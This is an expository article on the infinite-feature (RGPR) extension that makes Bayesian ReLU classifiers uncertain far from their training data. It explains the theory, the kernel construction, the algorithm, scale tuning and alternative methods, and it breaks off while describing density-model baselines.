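# Kristiadi's infinite-feature extension for Bayesian ReLU networks

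## Why Bayesian ReLU networks stay too confident far from their data

The infinite-feature extension makes a neural-network classifier maximally uncertain about inputs very far from its training data. *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2021) adds a random function to the output of an already trained classifier. The random function is a Gaussian process (GP), a probability distribution over functions, and is equivalent to infinitely many extra ReLU features. Its variance is close to zero near the training data and grows with the cube of the distance, so far away every class ends up with the same probability. A first version appeared in October 2020 as *Fixing Asymptotic Uncertainty of Bayesian Neural Networks with Infinite ReLU Features*, and the final one appeared at the machine-learning conference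 NeurIPS in December 2021.

The overconfidence that the method corrects comes from the shape of ReLU networks. In an earlier paper, the same three authors removed part of it by putting a probability distribution over the network's weights. They developed the extension to address the rest.

### What a ReLU network does with a distant input

A neural network passes its input, a list of numbers such as the brightness of each pixel, through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers by weights, adds constants called biases and, except in the last layer, applies a simple nonlinear function to each result. In a ReLU network that function is max(0, z), which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. The last layer gives one score per class, called a logit. Softmax turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials,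 so only the differences between logits matter. Confidence is the highest of these probabilities. With C classes it is at least 1/C, the value one would want for an input about which the training data carry no information (0.5 for two classes, 0.1 for ten).

A ReLU unit outputs its input when that input is positive and zero otherwise. As long as no unit switches between these two cases, the network only multiplies by fixed weights and adds, so its logits are a linear function of the input plus a constant. The input space therefore splits into finitely many flat-sided regions, each with its own linear function. Convolutional and residual layers, average and max pooling, and leaky ReLU all keep this structure.

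Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, worked out what this implies at a distance. Take an input x and multiply it by a scaling factor α. As α grows, the input moves outward along a straight ray. Each region is convex, so the ray crosses it in one unbroken stretch or not at all. Finitely many stretches have to cover an infinitely long ray, so one of them must itself be infinitely long. From some value of α onward, then, the input stays in a single outer region, and the logit of class k there is

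f_k(αx) = α (v_k · x) + a_k

where v_k and a_k no longer change. The gap between the logits of classes k and j grows at the constant rate (v_k − v_j) · x, and unless that rate is exactly zero the gap has no limit. Because of the exponential, a gap of 5 already means odds of about 150 to 1, and a gap of 10 odds of about 22,000 to 1. The class whose logit rises fastest takes all the probability, and confidence tends to 1.

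The theorem requires that no two classes have the same slope vector v within a region. It then holds for almost every x. Hein and colleagues call this condition very weak and can hardly imagine a normally trained network violating it unless the network's output is constant. They also point out that corrections applied to the finished logits cannot help. Temperature scaling, a standard correction that divides all logits by one constant, slows the growth of the gap but does not stop it. Rejecting low-confidence inputs also fails, because the network assigns high confidence to inputs far from the data.

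How much this matters in practice depends on the inputs. Pixel values lie between 0 and 1, so an image multiplied by 100 is no longer a valid image, and Hein and colleagues note that their theorem does not apply directly to such bounded data. It is more relevant to measurements with no natural upper limit. Some classifiers also behave differently. ReLU features grow with distance from the training points, whereas the features in radial basis function networks fade to zero, and Hein and colleagues prove that these networks give nearly equal class probabilities far away.

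### Averaging over the weights

Ordinary training produces a single setting of the weights, called a point estimate. A Bayesian neural network (BNN) instead has a probability distribution over the weights, here always a Gaussian, and predicts by averaging the class probabilities over it. Many settings fit the training data about equally well. Their predictions are similar near the data but differ far from it, so the average should be less confident there.

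Of the ways to get such a Gaussian, the Laplace approximation takes the least computation, and it needs no retraining. It centres the Gaussian on the trained weights and uses the inverse of the training loss's curvature there as the covariance, so weights get a small variance where the loss rises steeply and a large one where it is flat. The last-layer Laplace approximation (LLL) does this for the last layer alone and treats everything before it as a fixed set of features. Even in ResNet-152, a very deep image classifier, the last layer has only 2,048 inputs, so for a single output the main computation is inverting one 2,048 × 2,048 matrix.

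How far this averaging goes towards curing the fault is the subject of the earlier paper. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, analyse classifiers with two classes, for which one logit f is enough. The logistic function σ(f) = 1/(1 + e^(−f)) gives the probability of one class, and the confidence is σ(|f|). If the weights are Gaussian, and one approximates the network by a straight line in its weights around their mean, then the logit at any given input is Gaussian too. Its mean m is the logit of the trained network, and its variance v measures how much the logit moves when the weights vary. The average of σ over this Gaussian has no closed form, but the probit approximation comes near it:

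p ≈ σ( m / √(1 + πv/8) )

The derivation replaces σ with a rescaled Gaussian cumulative distribution function, which has almost the same S-shape and whose average can be computed exactly, and then converts the result back to σ. A larger variance shrinks the logit towards zero and the probability towards one half. The sign of the logit does not change, so the BNN chooses the same class as the trained network at every input and loses no accuracy.

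Now let the input move outward. In the outer region the mean logit is m = α (u · x) + c, where u is the slope vector and c a constant, so m grows like α. Both u and c depend on the weights. A small change in the weights therefore changes the logit by α times one fixed amount plus another fixed amount, and the variance, which goes with the square of such changes, grows like α². The formula has the square root of v in its denominator. That grows like α as well, and the two cancel:

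|m| / √(1 + πv/8) → |u · x| / √(πs²/8)

where s² is the variance of the slope u · x under the Gaussian. Confidence no longer tends to 1, but to a constant below it. It does not tend to one half either, except in the odd direction where u · x happens to be zero.

Kristiadi and colleagues put upper bounds on the constant. With a Gaussian over all the weights,

limiting confidence ≤ σ( ‖u‖ / ( s_min(J) √(π λ_min(Σ)/8) ) )

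Here ‖u‖ is the length of the slope vector and Σ the covariance of the weights. The smallest eigenvalue λ_min(Σ) is the variance in the direction where the Gaussian is narrowest. J is the matrix of derivatives of u with respect to the weights, and its smallest singular value s_min(J) measures how little the slope can respond to them. With a Gaussian over the last layer only, whose mean weights are μ, the bound becomes simpler:

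limiting confidence ≤ σ( ‖μ‖ / √(π λ_min(Σ)/8) )

The "just a bit" in the title refers to this last-layer version, since a distribution over one layer is enough to keep the limit below 1.

The proof does not settle how far below 1 the confidence stays, because it assumes both the worst alignment between input and slope and the direction of least variance, and a real input need not combine the two. With ‖μ‖ = 2 and λ_min(Σ) = 1, the last-layer bound is 0.96. With λ_min(Σ) = 0.01, it is 1 to more than ten decimal places, which rules out almost nothing. More training data does not lower the bound. For given weights, each further example can only add to the curvature of the loss in the last layer, which narrows the Gaussian and raises the bound.

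The proof also covers only two classes. The authors write that an extension to more classes is "not straightforward" and offer experiments for those cases instead of a theorem. The paper's title is therefore stronger than its result, which is that a Gaussian over the weights mitigates the overconfidence and leaves a limit on confidence that depends on the Gaussian.

### A plateau at 0.96

As an example of the overconfidence that remains, suppose that along some ray the mean logit is m = 2α, the variance is v = α², and the training data lie near α = 1. The point estimate has confidence σ(2α), while the Bayesian neural network has confidence σ(2α / √(1 + πα²/8)).

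| α | Mean logit m | Variance v | Confidence, point estimate | Confidence, BNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| 5 | 10 | 25 | 0.99995 | 0.95 |
| 10 | 20 | 100 | above 0.99999 | 0.96 |
| 100 | 200 | 10,000 | 1 to all practical purposes | 0.96 |

The point estimate's confidence tends to 1, while the BNN's levels off near 0.96, although 0.5 would be right. Perhaps surprisingly, the BNN is more confident at α = 100 than it was on the data. Kristiadi and colleagues prove that in networks without biases, confidence rises towards its plateau once the input has reached the outer region. With biases, it can also fall towards the plateau.

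We can explain the plateau without the probit formula. Each draw of the weights is an ordinary ReLU network, so by Hein's theorem it gives some class a probability of nearly 1 far enough from the data. The BNN averages over these draws, so its confidence approaches the share of draws that predict the most common class. In the example, the slope of the logit has mean 2 and standard deviation 1, so about 98% of the draws have a positive slope and the exact average tends to 0.98. (The probit approximation gives 0.96.) With C classes, confidence far from the data falls to 1/C only if the draws split evenly among the classes, and nothing in training makes them do so. Kristiadi and colleagues use the term "asymptotic overconfidence" for confidence that stays above 1/C however far the input moves. In their 2021 measurements, it was worst on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits.

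The BNN, once linearised in its weights, is also a Gaussian process (GP), a distribution over functions whose values at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. A mean function and a kernel determine a GP. The kernel gives the covariance of the values at two inputs, or the variance if the inputs are the same. Here the mean is the trained network, and the kernel at a single input is v. The BNN has finitely many weights, and the effect of each grows at most linearly with α, so v cannot grow faster than α². At that rate, the ratio levels off above zero. Faster growth would take it to zero, and the 2021 extension adds a variance that grows like α³.

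### Why a wider prior is no cure

One way to lower the plateau in a Laplace approximation is to spread the weights out more by raising the prior variance, which expresses how large the weights could plausibly be before any data come in. Kristiadi and colleagues prove that confidence falls toward a limit as the prior variance rises, and returns to the point estimate's confidence as the variance shrinks to zero. This holds for any input, so a high prior variance reduces overconfidence far from the data but also lowers confidence on the training data.

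Suppose in the example that a wider prior multiplies v by 100 everywhere. The plateau drops from 0.96 to 0.58, but the confidence at α = 1 also drops, from 0.84 to 0.58. The classifier is now about as unsure of the inputs it learned from as of inputs a hundred times further out. Real networks lose somewhat less confidence near the data, because a wider prior has little effect on combinations of weights that the data already determine well, but the conflict remains. The prior variance is usually chosen by how well the classifier predicts held-out examples. This does not resolve the conflict, because those examples lie near the training data. The 2020 paper compromises by looking for a variance that gives both good predictions on held-out examples and low confidence on images of random noise. No finite variance brings the far-away confidence down to exactly one half.

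### Which networks have the fault

The argument holds only if the logits keep growing with α. They do in fully connected ReLU networks, and also in the convolutional LeNet and the residual ResNet-18, the two architectures in the 2021 experiments. Many other networks contain a layer that stops the growth. Layer normalisation, for example, subtracts the mean of the activations that a single input produces in a layer, then divides by their standard deviation. If all the activations grow like α, so does their standard deviation, and the division cancels the growth. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (Rashid, Hacker and colleagues, 2024), which Kristiadi co-wrote, points out that everything after such a layer stays bounded, including the logits. The gap between two classes' logits therefore cannot become infinite, and confidence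 cannot tend to 1.

Batch normalisation does not offer this protection. After training, it rescales its inputs with fixed statistics from the training data, so the layer is another linear map. As Rashid and colleagues note, it keeps the logits bounded on the training set but not on test inputs, which may lie arbitrarily far from that set.

Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, reach a similar result by a different method, studying infinitely wide, fully connected networks trained to convergence on regression problems and averaging over the random initial weights. One layer normalisation anywhere in the network keeps the expected output bounded for every input, whatever the training set. Without any, the expected output grows without limit for some training sets. In their experiments with small ReLU networks on one-dimensional curves,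 the plain network continued the local trend at the edge of the data indefinitely, while the outputs of the normalised versions soon levelled off.

But confidence can still be high when the logits are bounded. If the gap between two classes' logits stops growing at 10, the confidence is still 0.99995. The size of the bound depends on the weights, and Ziomek and colleagues also show that for some networks with layer normalisation, no single bound covers all the weights that fit the training data best. Layer normalisation prevents confidence from converging to exactly 1, but it doesn't affect whether confidence falls to 1/C.

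Nearly all large models now use layers of this kind. *Bug or Feature²* (Shvetsov, Serkov and colleagues, 2026) reports that most current language models, including the Llama, Mistral, Gemma, Qwen and DeepSeek families, use RMSNorm, which divides the activations by their root mean square without first subtracting their mean. The factor α cancels in RMSNorm too, so the argument about bounded logits still applies. Classical vision transformers use layer normalisation, while *ViT-5* (2026), an updated design for image models, uses RMSNorm throughout. Some recent transformers replace normalisation with functions that are also bounded. *Transformers without Normalization* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses a tanh function, and *Stronger Normalization-Free Transformers* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses a rescaled Gaussian distribution function. Confidence that tends to exactly 1 is therefore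 mostly a problem for plain and convolutional ReLU classifiers, including the many residual networks that use batch normalisation.

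## How infinitely many ReLU features are added, and why confidence then falls to chance

The confidence of a plain or convolutional ReLU classifier falls to chance far from its data only if the variance of the added random function grows faster than α². Kristiadi and colleagues build such a function from ReLU features, which also make up the network. They start with one-dimensional inputs.

### Evenly spaced kinks

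A feature max(0, x − c) is zero up to its kink at c and rises with slope 1 after it. Place K such features at even spacing, with kinks c_1, …, c_K between 0 and an endpoint L, and add them up with random weights:

g(x) = w_1 max(0, x − c_1) + … + w_K max(0, x − c_K)

The weights are independent Gaussians with mean zero and variance σ²L/K. (The constant σ² sets the overall scale and has nothing to do with the logistic function σ.) A weighted sum of Gaussians is Gaussian, so g is a GP for any K. Its mean is zero, and its variance at x is

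Var g(x) = σ² (L/K) Σ max(0, x − c_i)²

For large K, L/K is practically the gap between neighbouring kinks, so the sum adds up the areas of thin strips under the curve (x − c)². Features with kinks beyond x are still zero at x and contribute nothing. As K grows, the strips fill the whole area from 0 to x:

Var g(x) → σ² ∫₀ˣ (x − c)² dc = σ²x³/3

The variance grows like x³ because, as x moves outward, the number of active features grows like x and each one's squared value grows like x². The factor 1/K in the weight variance keeps the sum finite as the number of features, K, goes to infinity.

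The same calculation gives the covariance between the values at two inputs a and x, with 0 < a ≤ x:

k(a, x) = σ² ∫₀ᵃ (a − c)(x − c) dc = σ² (a²x/2 − a³/6)

This is the cubic spline kernel, long familiar in statistics. It gets its name because the mean curve of a GP fitted to data consists of cubic pieces. The endpoint L appears in neither result, so it can go to infinity.

### Infinity alone is not enough

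Suppose instead that L stays where it is. Past the last kink every feature is active, and g(x) is a straight line with a random slope and a random intercept. Its variance grows only quadratically, just like that of a BNN in its outer region. Packing more features into the same interval does not help. With infinitely many kinks between 0 and L, the variance at any x beyond L is

σ² (Lx² − L²x + L³/3)

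For σ² = 1 and L = 10, this is about 9.9 million at x = 1,000, compared with 333 million if the kinks continue forever.

The best-known kernel for infinitely many ReLU features has the same shortcoming. Cho and Saul proposed the family of arc-cosine kernels in 2009, and *Analysis and Extension of Arc-Cosine Kernels for Large Margin Classification* (2011) studies their geometry. The first-order member corresponds to one infinitely wide layer of units max(0, w · x) with random Gaussian w. For two inputs at an angle θ, *Quadrature-based features for kernel approximation* (2018) gives it as

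k_1(x, y) = (‖x‖ ‖y‖ / π) (sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ)

At y = x the angle is zero and the formula reduces to ‖x‖², which is quadratic. These units have no biases, so all their kinks pass through the origin, and a ray that starts there never crosses one. *Deep Neural Networks as Point Estimates for Deep Gaussian Processes* (2021) notes that the functions that belong to this kernel have the form ‖x‖ g(x/‖x‖), which is linear along any ray from the origin.

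Any kernel whose variance grows faster than quadratically would produce the same limit as the cubic spline kernel. Higher-order arc-cosine kernels meet this condition; the second-order one has variance 3‖x‖⁴. In *Low-Cost Bayesian Methods for Fixing Neural Networks’ Overconfidence*, a doctoral thesis that covers the same construction, Kristiadi (2022) prefers the cubic spline kernel because the higher-order kernels no longer correspond to ReLU features.

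Parhi, Bohra and colleagues (2024) derive the cubic rate differently in *Random ReLU Neural Networks as Non-Gaussian Processes*. They place kinks at random over the whole input space, with the same average density everywhere, and give the features independent random weights. In several dimensions, a kink is a flat surface, the set of points where w · x = b. They add a linear function and a constant to each feature so that the random function has zero value and zero slope at the origin. If the weights have finite variance, the variance of the function is then a constant times ‖x‖³, however low the density of kinks. Cubic growth therefore depends on the kinks continuing indefinitely, since even infinitely many in a bounded interval would not produce it.

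### Both directions and many dimensions

The cubic spline kernel is zero for negative x because all its features point to the right. Kristiadi and colleagues add mirror-image features, max(0, −x − c), that point to the left. The two halves are independent and each is zero on the other's side, so the variance becomes σ²|x|³/3 and the covariance between a positive and a negative input is zero.

For an input with N components, such as the pixels of an image, they apply this kernel to each component separately and take the average. The result is the double-sided cubic spline (DSCS) kernel. Its variance at x is

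k(x, x) = (σ²/3N) (|x_1|³ + … + |x_N|³)

Averaging the one-dimensional kernels gives extra variance to any point with at least one non-zero component. Multiplying all components by α multiplies this variance by exactly α³. A product of the kernels would also be a valid kernel, but it would be zero whenever any component is zero. The point (1000, 0) would then get no extra variance despite its distance from the origin, and neither would any image with even one pixel at zero.

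The averaged kernel's variance depends on an input's direction as well as its distance from the origin. At a given distance, the variance is largest for an input along one coordinate axis and smallest for one whose components all have equal magnitude. The ratio between the two is √N for N components, or 28 for the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit. By contrast, rotating the input space does not change the covariance formula of Parhi and colleagues. In one dimension, their formula agrees with the DSCS kernel up to a constant factor.

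### Attaching the random function to a trained network

For a network with one output, Kristiadi and colleagues now define

f̃ = f + f̂

where f is the trained BNN and f̂ is a GP with mean zero and the DSCS kernel. They call the sum ReLU-GP residual (RGPR), because the GP represents the uncertainty that the BNN lacks. Statisticians have used GPs to model what a simpler model leaves unexplained since the 1970s, but they fit the GP to the data. RGPR leaves it exactly as it was before any data came in.

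The paper argues for this shortcut in Proposition 2. Before conditioning on the data, f̃ is a GP whose mean is the trained network and whose kernel is the BNN's covariance plus k. Conditioning adds a correction to the mean and subtracts another from the variance. Both depend on the kernel between pairs of training points, and between training points and the test point. If the inputs are centred and scaled so that the training data lie close to the origin, k is almost zero for all these pairs. It therefore has almost no effect on the corrections and remains only in the variance at the test point.

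That leaves corrections due to the BNN's own covariance, and Kristiadi and colleagues argue that these too are negligible once the BNN fits the training data well. The correction to the mean is proportional to the gap between the targets and the network's outputs, which training has made small. The correction to the variance, they argue, is small because the BNN has little variance at the training points. The output at an input x is then approximately Gaussian:

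f̃(x) ~ N( m(x), v(x) + k(x, x) )

Here m and v are the BNN's mean logit and variance, as before. The method changes only the variance, so one can apply it to any ReLU BNN after training.

The first version of the paper, *Fixing Asymptotic Uncertainty of Bayesian Neural Networks with Infinite ReLU Features* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020), gives a more intuitive reason why no retraining is necessary. The kinks lie away from the data and the features point outward, so the features are zero or nearly zero on every training example. Even if their weights were included in training, the gradients would be close to zero and the weights would stay where they were.

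The kernel's size near the data depends on how the inputs are scaled. In one dimension with σ² = 1, it adds a variance of 0.0003 at x = 0.1 and 333 at x = 10. Dividing all inputs by a number s divides the kernel by s³, which is equivalent to choosing a smaller σ². Shrinking the data towards the origin therefore means the GP changes the predictions there less, but it also begins to matter only farther out.

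With two classes, the predicted class stays the same, as it did for the BNN. With more than two, adding k to every variance can change the predicted class if the logits have different variances, because the class with the highest mean logit then need not have the highest average probability.

### From cubic variance to equal probabilities

For C classes, RGPR adds C independent copies of the GP, one to each logit. The copies must be independent because adding the same random function to every logit would leave the differences between logits, and therefore the probabilities, unchanged.

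Lemma 3 shows that the variance of every logit grows like α³ when any non-zero input x is multiplied by α. Once αx has reached its outer region, the BNN's own variance is quadratic in α. The kernel adds exactly α³ k(x, x), which dominates the quadratic as α grows. This term is positive because at least one component of x is non-zero.

Theorem 4 turns this into a statement about probabilities. It uses the version of the probit approximation for several classes, which shrinks each mean logit m_i before applying softmax:

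p_c ≈ exp(m_c κ_c) / Σ exp(m_i κ_i), with κ_i = 1 / √(1 + π(v_i + k)/8)

The mean logits grow at most like α. The factors κ_i fall like α^(−3/2), so each product m_i κ_i falls like 1/√α. More exactly, if u_i is the slope vector of class i in the outer region,

m_i κ_i ≈ (u_i · x) / √(π k(x, x)/8) · 1/√α

All the products tend to zero, so every exponential tends to 1 and the probability of each class tends to 1/C. This holds for any number of classes C and every direction.

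The limit does not depend on the BNN's variance. Setting v_i = 0, which amounts to adding the GP to an ordinary point estimate, still gives a confidence of 1/C. The BNN matters closer to the training data, where the kernel is still small and nearly all the uncertainty comes from the distribution over the weights.

In the earlier example, the mean logit is 2α and the BNN variance is α². For one-dimensional data at x = 1 with σ² = 0.3, the extension adds a kernel variance of 0.1α³.

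| α | BNN variance | Kernel variance | Confidence, BNN | Confidence, RGPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 5 | 25 | 12.5 | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| 10 | 100 | 100 | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 100,000 | 0.96 | 0.72 |
| 1,000 | 1 million | 100 million | 0.96 | 0.58 |
| 10,000 | 100 million | 100 billion | 0.96 | 0.53 |

At the data (α = 1), the two classifiers' confidence differs by less than half a percentage point. As α increases, confidence under RGPR rises to a peak of 0.93 at about α = 3.7, then falls. Theorem 4 allows this rise because it concerns only the limit. The fall is slow because the shrunken logit decreases like 1/√α, so a distant input must move four times as far away to halve the gap between its confidence and 0.5. Confidence drops below 0.6 at about α = 610 and below 0.51 only at about α = 64,000. A larger σ² would speed up the fall but also add more variance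 at the data.

### Does the proof hold up?

The paper leaves several steps open to question. The checks below are not from the paper, and none of them overturns the limit.

Proposition 2 assumes that the test point lies near the origin, like the training data, but Theorem 4 applies the resulting formula to test points arbitrarily far away. For a distant x and a training point a, both positive, the kernel's covariance is σ²(a²x/2 − a³/6), which is not negligible when x is large but grows only linearly in x. Exact conditioning would therefore shift the mean by an amount that grows at most like α and reduce the variance by at most order α². The variance would still grow like α³, and confidence would still approach 1/C. This is because features whose kinks lie further from the origin than the outermost training point are zero on the data, so their weights keep their prior. However, a full GP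 calculation could tilt the mean away from the trained network's output far from the data, and RGPR leaves that tilt out.

Kristiadi and colleagues' argument for ignoring the BNN's own variance correction does not show that the correction is small. They bound it by the largest eigenvalue of C⁻¹ times the sum of the squared covariances between the test point and the training points, where C is the covariance matrix of the BNN's outputs at the M training points. Small variances at the training points make those covariances small, but they also make the eigenvalue large. After both effects, the upper bound is still at least M times the BNN's variance at the test point. (If there are more training points than random weights, C has no inverse unless one adds observation noise, as Kristiadi and colleagues did in the first version.) A better reason for leaving the correction out is that the Gaussian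 over the weights already comes from the training data, and conditioning on the same data again would count them twice. Leaving it out does not affect the limit, because the correction cannot exceed the BNN's own variance, and Kristiadi and colleagues point out that it grows only like α².

Theorem 4 also relies on two approximations, a network that is linear in its weights and the probit formula, but its conclusion holds without either. For any single draw of the weights, the logits at αx grow at most linearly in α, while the GP adds independent noise of size α^1.5 to each. When α is large enough, the noise determines which logit is highest. Because the noise has the same distribution for every class, each class has the highest logit in a share 1/C of the draws, and the exact average of the probabilities tends to 1/C. In the example, the exact average is about 0.73 at α = 100 and 0.58 at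 α = 1,000, close to the probit values. Each individual draw still assigns nearly all the probability to a single class, so the uniform result appears only when many draws are averaged.

Lemma 1, which supports Proposition 2, appears to contain a slip. It states that if the squared lengths ‖x‖² and ‖x′‖² are at most δ, with δ between 0 and 1, then k(x, x′) is of order δ³. The proof relies on each component being at most δ, but a bound of δ on the squared length only implies |x_i| ≤ √δ. For δ = 0.01, a component can be as large as 0.1, and its cube is then 0.001, whereas δ³ is 0.000001. The correct order is therefore δ^1.5. The lemma would be right if δ bounded the length itself. The published version states the lemma the same way, and Kristiadi's thesis repeats both the statement and the proof.

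The slip also affects the error rates in Proposition 2, which contain a factor δ⁶. The proof gets this factor by multiplying two errors of order δ³, one in the covariances with the test point and one in the matrix inverse. This is a second mistake, because errors in the two factors of a product add to first order. With both mistakes corrected, the approximation error shrinks like δ^1.5 for a fixed, invertible C, much more slowly than stated. It still goes to zero as the data move closer to the origin, so the conclusion that the GP barely affects predictions there holds. Lemma 3 and Theorem 4 do not use the rate.

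## What it takes to use the method, and what the alternatives cost

Theorem 4 concerns inputs infinitely far from the data. In practice, a classifier more often receives inputs that are unfamiliar but not distant, such as a photograph of a shirt given to a network trained on digits. The DSCS kernel, applied to the raw input, hardly affects these cases. If all pixels lie between 0 and 1, their average cube is at most 1, so the kernel gives any image a variance of at most σ²/3. A digit with a tenth of its pixels white and the rest black gets σ²/30. Other images can have at most ten times that variance, and most have much less, so a σ² small enough to have little effect on the digits also has little effect on the shirt.

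### Applying the kernel to hidden layers

Kristiadi and colleagues therefore apply the kernel to the network's hidden layers as well. An image can resemble the training data in its pixel values and still produce unusual activations deeper in the network. Each layer gets its own independent GP with its own scale σ_l², and the random function added to a logit is the sum of all of them. Variances of independent functions add up, so the total is

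k(x) = Σ_l (σ_l² / 3N_l) Σ_i |z_i|³

where l runs from 0 (the input) to L − 1 (the last hidden layer) and N_l is the number of activations in layer l. Each z_i is a standardised activation: the raw value minus its mean over the training data, divided by its standard deviation there. Hidden activations need this step because, unlike inputs, they need not lie near the origin. For ResNet-18, Kristiadi and colleagues use only the outputs of the residual blocks.

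Standardising centres the activations on zero but does not make them small. If they are roughly normally distributed, |z|³ averages about 1.6, so each layer contributes a kernel variance of about 0.53σ_l² for a typical training image. An unfamiliar input whose standardised activations all have magnitude 5 has an average |z|³ of 125, 78 times as much. With a single layer and σ_l² = 0.1, the kernel variance is 0.05 for the training image and 4.2 for the unfamiliar input. At a mean logit of 2 and a BNN variance of 1, confidence stays at 0.84 for the training image and drops to 0.76 for the unfamiliar input.

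The variance on the training data is close to zero only if the scales σ_l² are small, so the tuning has to keep them small. Kristiadi and colleagues also allow dividing by r standard deviations instead of one, but they set r = 1 because a larger r has the same effect as a smaller σ_l².

The far-away limit still holds after the change. Hidden activations grow at most linearly with α, so no layer's variance grows faster than α³, and the input's own term still grows at that rate. Nearby inputs have no such guarantee. For example, if the network maps a shirt to activations typical of a digit, the shirt gets the variance that a digit would get.

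### Algorithm 1, line by line

Algorithm 1 in the paper gives the complete procedure for one prediction. It needs a test input x, a BNN with mean weights μ and covariance Σ, the fitted scales, the stored means and standard deviations of the activations, and the number of samples S.

1. Run x through the network with the mean weights μ and keep the activations of every hidden layer.
2. Standardise them, evaluate the kernel at each layer and add up the results to get the variance k(x).
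3. Begin a loop over the samples s = 1, …, S.
4. Draw a set of weights from the Gaussian with mean μ and covariance Σ.
5. Run x through the network with these weights to get C logits.
6. Draw C independent Gaussian numbers with mean zero and variance k(x).
7. Add one of them to each logit.
8. End the loop.
9. Apply softmax to each of the S sets of logits and return the average.

Lines 1, 2, 6 and 7 add one forward pass, L kernel evaluations and S × C random numbers to ordinary prediction with a BNN. With ten weight samples, the network runs eleven times instead of ten, and if there are ten classes, line 6 draws 100 random numbers. A kernel evaluation averages cubed absolute activations, which takes a few operations per activation, whereas a fully connected layer multiplies each activation by a separate weight for every unit in the next layer. None of these steps uses the training images.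 Kristiadi and colleagues call the overhead negligible, which these counts support, but they report no running times.

LLL doesn't even need the extra pass, because the layers below the last one have fixed weights. A single pass gives both the activations for the kernel and the features that all the sampled last layers share. Instead of sampling, one can also add k(x) to each logit's variance and use the probit formula.

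Far from the data, sampling can overstate the model's confidence, because the average over S samples is little more than a count of how often each class came out on top. When ten samples are spread at random over ten classes, the most frequent class gets 2.7 of them on average, so the reported confidence is about 0.27, although the exact average is 0.1. With 100 samples, the reported confidence is still about 0.15. Drawing more samples reduces this error and takes little extra compute, since one can draw many noise vectors for each set of weights without running the network again.

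### Choosing the scales

The method has one scale to set per layer, counting the input, which makes four for LeNet and five for ResNet-18. A GP's scale is usually set by maximising the marginal likelihood, the probability of the training labels averaged over the random functions. Here that would require the derivatives of the network's outputs with respect to its weights and a matrix of kernel values for all pairs of training points. Kristiadi and colleagues instead choose the scales that give the best predictions on 2,000 images held out from each test set.

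Tuning the scales uses gradient descent but needs no backpropagation through the network. The scales affect a prediction only through k(x), a weighted sum of L numbers that stay fixed during tuning. One can therefore compute these numbers and the sampled logits once per image, store them, and then adjust only the four or five scales.

One objective is the log-likelihood of the held-out labels:

L_LL = Σ log p(y | x)

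Since the held-out images resemble the training data, this objective contains no direct reason to make the variance large elsewhere, and Kristiadi and colleagues find that it tends to leave the classifier overconfident outside the data. Their other objective adds a term for images that belong to no class:

L_OOD = L_LL + (λ/C) Σ Σ_c log p(c | x), with λ = 0.5

The outer sum runs over noise images made by shuffling the pixels of the original images, blurring the result and rescaling the contrast. The added term is highest when all classes are equally probable. With ten classes, a uniform prediction contributes −2.3 before it is multiplied by the weight λ, while a prediction of 0.91 for one class and 0.01 for each of the others contributes −4.2. The term helps the classifier detect unfamiliar inputs but worsens its calibration on familiar ones.

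The fitted scales for CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes, depend heavily on the objective. The last row uses ImageNet photographs, shrunk to the same size, instead of the noise.

| Objective | Input | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out likelihood only | 0.0036 | 0.0005 | 0.0008 | 0.0018 | 0.0028 |
| With noise images | 47 | 0.0008 | 0.0013 | 0.0059 | 0.0019 |
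| With ImageNet photographs | 0.024 | 0.91 | 0.0030 | 0.0049 | 0.0053 |

With noise images, the scale for the input rises by a factor of about 13,000. With photographs, most of the increase is in the scale for the first block instead, presumably because their pixel values are too similar to those of CIFAR-10 for the input kernel to separate them. If the standardised pixels are roughly normal, a scale of 47 adds a variance of about 25 to every logit of a typical training image, which is hard to reconcile with the premise that the GP does not affect predictions on the training data. Kristiadi and colleagues acknowledge that the noise term improves detection but makes Proposition 2 less exact.

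Small scales also mean that the far-away guarantee takes effect further out. If all the scales are a thousand times smaller, an input has to be about a thousand times further out before the network's confidence in its prediction falls to the same level.

### Fitting a GP to the errors

Unlike RGPR, earlier methods that add a GP to a trained network must fit the GP to the data. *Quantifying Point-Prediction Uncertainty in Neural Networks via Residual Estimation* (Qiu, Meyerson and Miikkulainen, 2019) proposes RIO, which fits a GP to the differences between the network's predictions and the true values. The GP's kernel compares both the inputs and the network's outputs. The fitted GP supplies error bars and corrects the network's predictions. On a small dataset about yachts, the correction reduced the average error from 2.30 to 1.46.

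Exact inference takes time proportional to the cube of the number of training points n, and memory proportional to its square. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, the kernel matrix has 2.5 billion entries and takes up 20 gigabytes at double precision. A sparse approximation summarises the data with m representative points and reduces the time to the order of nm², which is 2,500 times less when m = 1,000.

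In Qiu and colleagues' work on regression, RIO's correction made predictions more accurate, but Kristiadi and colleagues point out that nothing guarantees that it preserves the original network's accuracy. RIO also lacks the far-away guarantee, because its kernel is a sum of radial basis functions, whose variance has a fixed ceiling. Replacing that kernel with the DSCS kernel removes the ceiling, but it doesn't remove the computation needed for inference. Kristiadi and colleagues use this variant, GP-DSCS, as a baseline.

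### Density models and an extra class

A classifier can also reach equal probabilities far away without any distribution over functions. Meinke and Hein (2019), in *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know*, combine a network with two density models, one for the training data and one for a broad collection of other images:

p(y | x) = ( p_net(y | x) p_in(x) + p_out(x)/C ) / ( p_in(x) + p_out(x) )

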